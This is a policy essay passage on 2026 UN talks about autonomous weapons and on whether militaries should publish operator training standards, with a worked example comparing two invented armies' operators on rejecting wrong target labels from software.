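The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The following week, the group's chair told delegates that the agreed measures were based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and likely effects, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He did not mention a duty to publish training. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Russia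 said that states should decide the specific forms and methods of human control for themselves, which leaves little room for an international training standard.

On the day the report was adopted, Türkiye's delegate said, according to the United Nations transcript, that nothing in it should be read as requiring states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data sets. "Training data" here means the examples from which software learns, not the courses that operators take. Still, a state this protective of its software may be reluctant to publish which of the software's errors its operators practise on.

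The text may not apply to many loitering munitions. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) explains that the report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target without intervention by its operator. The chair said that a weapon's capability matters, rather than its purpose or main function. A Mini Harpy would therefore probably qualify even when its operator approves the attack, because it also has an autonomous mode. A munition that can only follow a vehicle its operator has marked probably would not qualify.

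The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) called the characterisation essential and opposed any reduction in its scope. But even read broadly, the characterisation excludes weapons whose software suggests a target and cannot attack without approval, although automation bias is a particular danger for their operators. A publication rule meant to address automation bias would have to cover these weapons explicitly. The Political Declaration avoids this gap because it covers military AI in general.

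On 21 November 2026, states in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. Most favoured a legally binding agreement, while countries that have the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The Science Diplomat reported that month that experts have two years to draw up a text, and that states have not decided whether it will be binding. The decision creates an opportunity to propose that militaries publish their training standards, although it does not itself require them to.

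### Comparing two invented armies

Suppose two armies use loitering munitions whose software labels possible launchers, and both publish their training hours and the results of a test with 200 wrong labels. Army A's operators train for 200 hours and reject 183 of the wrong labels (91.5%). Army B's operators train for 60 hours and reject 163 (81.5%). Army A looks better prepared on both measures.

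But Army B's test was harder. In Army A's test, 180 of the wrong labels were on easy vehicles, such as buses, that look nothing like launchers, and 20 were on lorries carrying pipes. In Army B's test, 50 were on easy vehicles and 150 were on lorries carrying pipes. The two armies then took a shared test with 100 easy vehicles and 100 lorries carrying pipes, all wrongly labelled, and 800 genuine launchers that the software had labelled correctly.

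| | Army A | Army B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels rejected, own test | 183 of 200 | 163 of 200 |
| Easy wrong labels rejected, shared test | 95 of 100 | 98 of 100 |
| Hard wrong labels rejected, shared test | 60 of 100 | 76 of 100 |
| All wrong labels rejected, shared test | 155 of 200 | 174 of 200 |
| Correct labels rejected, shared test | 32 of 800 | 96 of 800 |

Army B's operators do better on both kinds of wrong label. They had looked worse only because their own test contained far more of the hard kind. The difference of 9.5 percentage points on the shared test has a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 17 points, if the trials are independent. With only 40 wrong labels and the same percentages, the difference could easily have been due to chance.

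As the last row shows, Army B's operators also reject three times as many correct labels, so which army does better overall depends on how a government weighs the two kinds of error. In this test, Army B does better if accepting a wrong label is more than about 3.4 times as bad as rejecting a correct one. If only 5% of labels were wrong, which might be more realistic, this threshold would rise to 16. Outsiders therefore cannot work out which operators would cause less harm unless armies publish the two error rates and the share of labels that are wrong in the field.

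The shared test compares operators, not whole weapons. Suppose that Army A's software is wrong 5% of the time and Army B's 15%, and that the operators accept wrong labels as often as they did in the test. Per 1,000 labels, Army A would approve about 11 wrong targets and Army B about 20, even though Army B's operators are more careful. An army could therefore use good operator scores to hide poor software unless it also published the software's accuracy, which militaries and manufacturers tend to prefer to keep secret.

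The scores also do not measure how much of the error is due to automation bias. Measuring that requires a control group of operators who see no labels. Suppose that the control group mistakes 38 of the 200 wrongly labelled vehicles for launchers in Army A and only eight in Army B. Operators who saw the labels accepted 45 of the wrong ones in Army A and 26 in Army B, so the labels added seven errors in Army A and 18 in Army B. Army B's operators are better at recognising vehicles but more easily misled by the software. They need practice in disagreeing with it, while Army A's operators mainly need practice in telling lorries from launchers.

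A fair comparison also requires both armies to choose the operators at random, because either could otherwise send its 20 best. They would have to give the date and software version, and test operators at the same interval after training. The shared test would also need some runs in which a bus arrives after approval.

A group of allies could build a shared test without using secret combat footage. They could film lorries, buses and launchers on a range, keep the clips secret until every army had taken the test, and then publish them and film new ones. States already do something more modest by working through common scenarios. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists four workshops at the expert group's last session in which delegates could discuss realistic uses of autonomous weapons and the legal questions they raise. The workshops did not test operators, but agreeing on what happens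 in a scenario is the first step towards a test that two armies could take.

Rival militaries are unlikely to let one another's examiners into their simulators. They could each run the same test clips and publish the totals, but outsiders could not be sure that the operators had not seen the clips before. Allies could send observers to one another's tests, which would make cheating harder, and then decide together how much of the results to publish.
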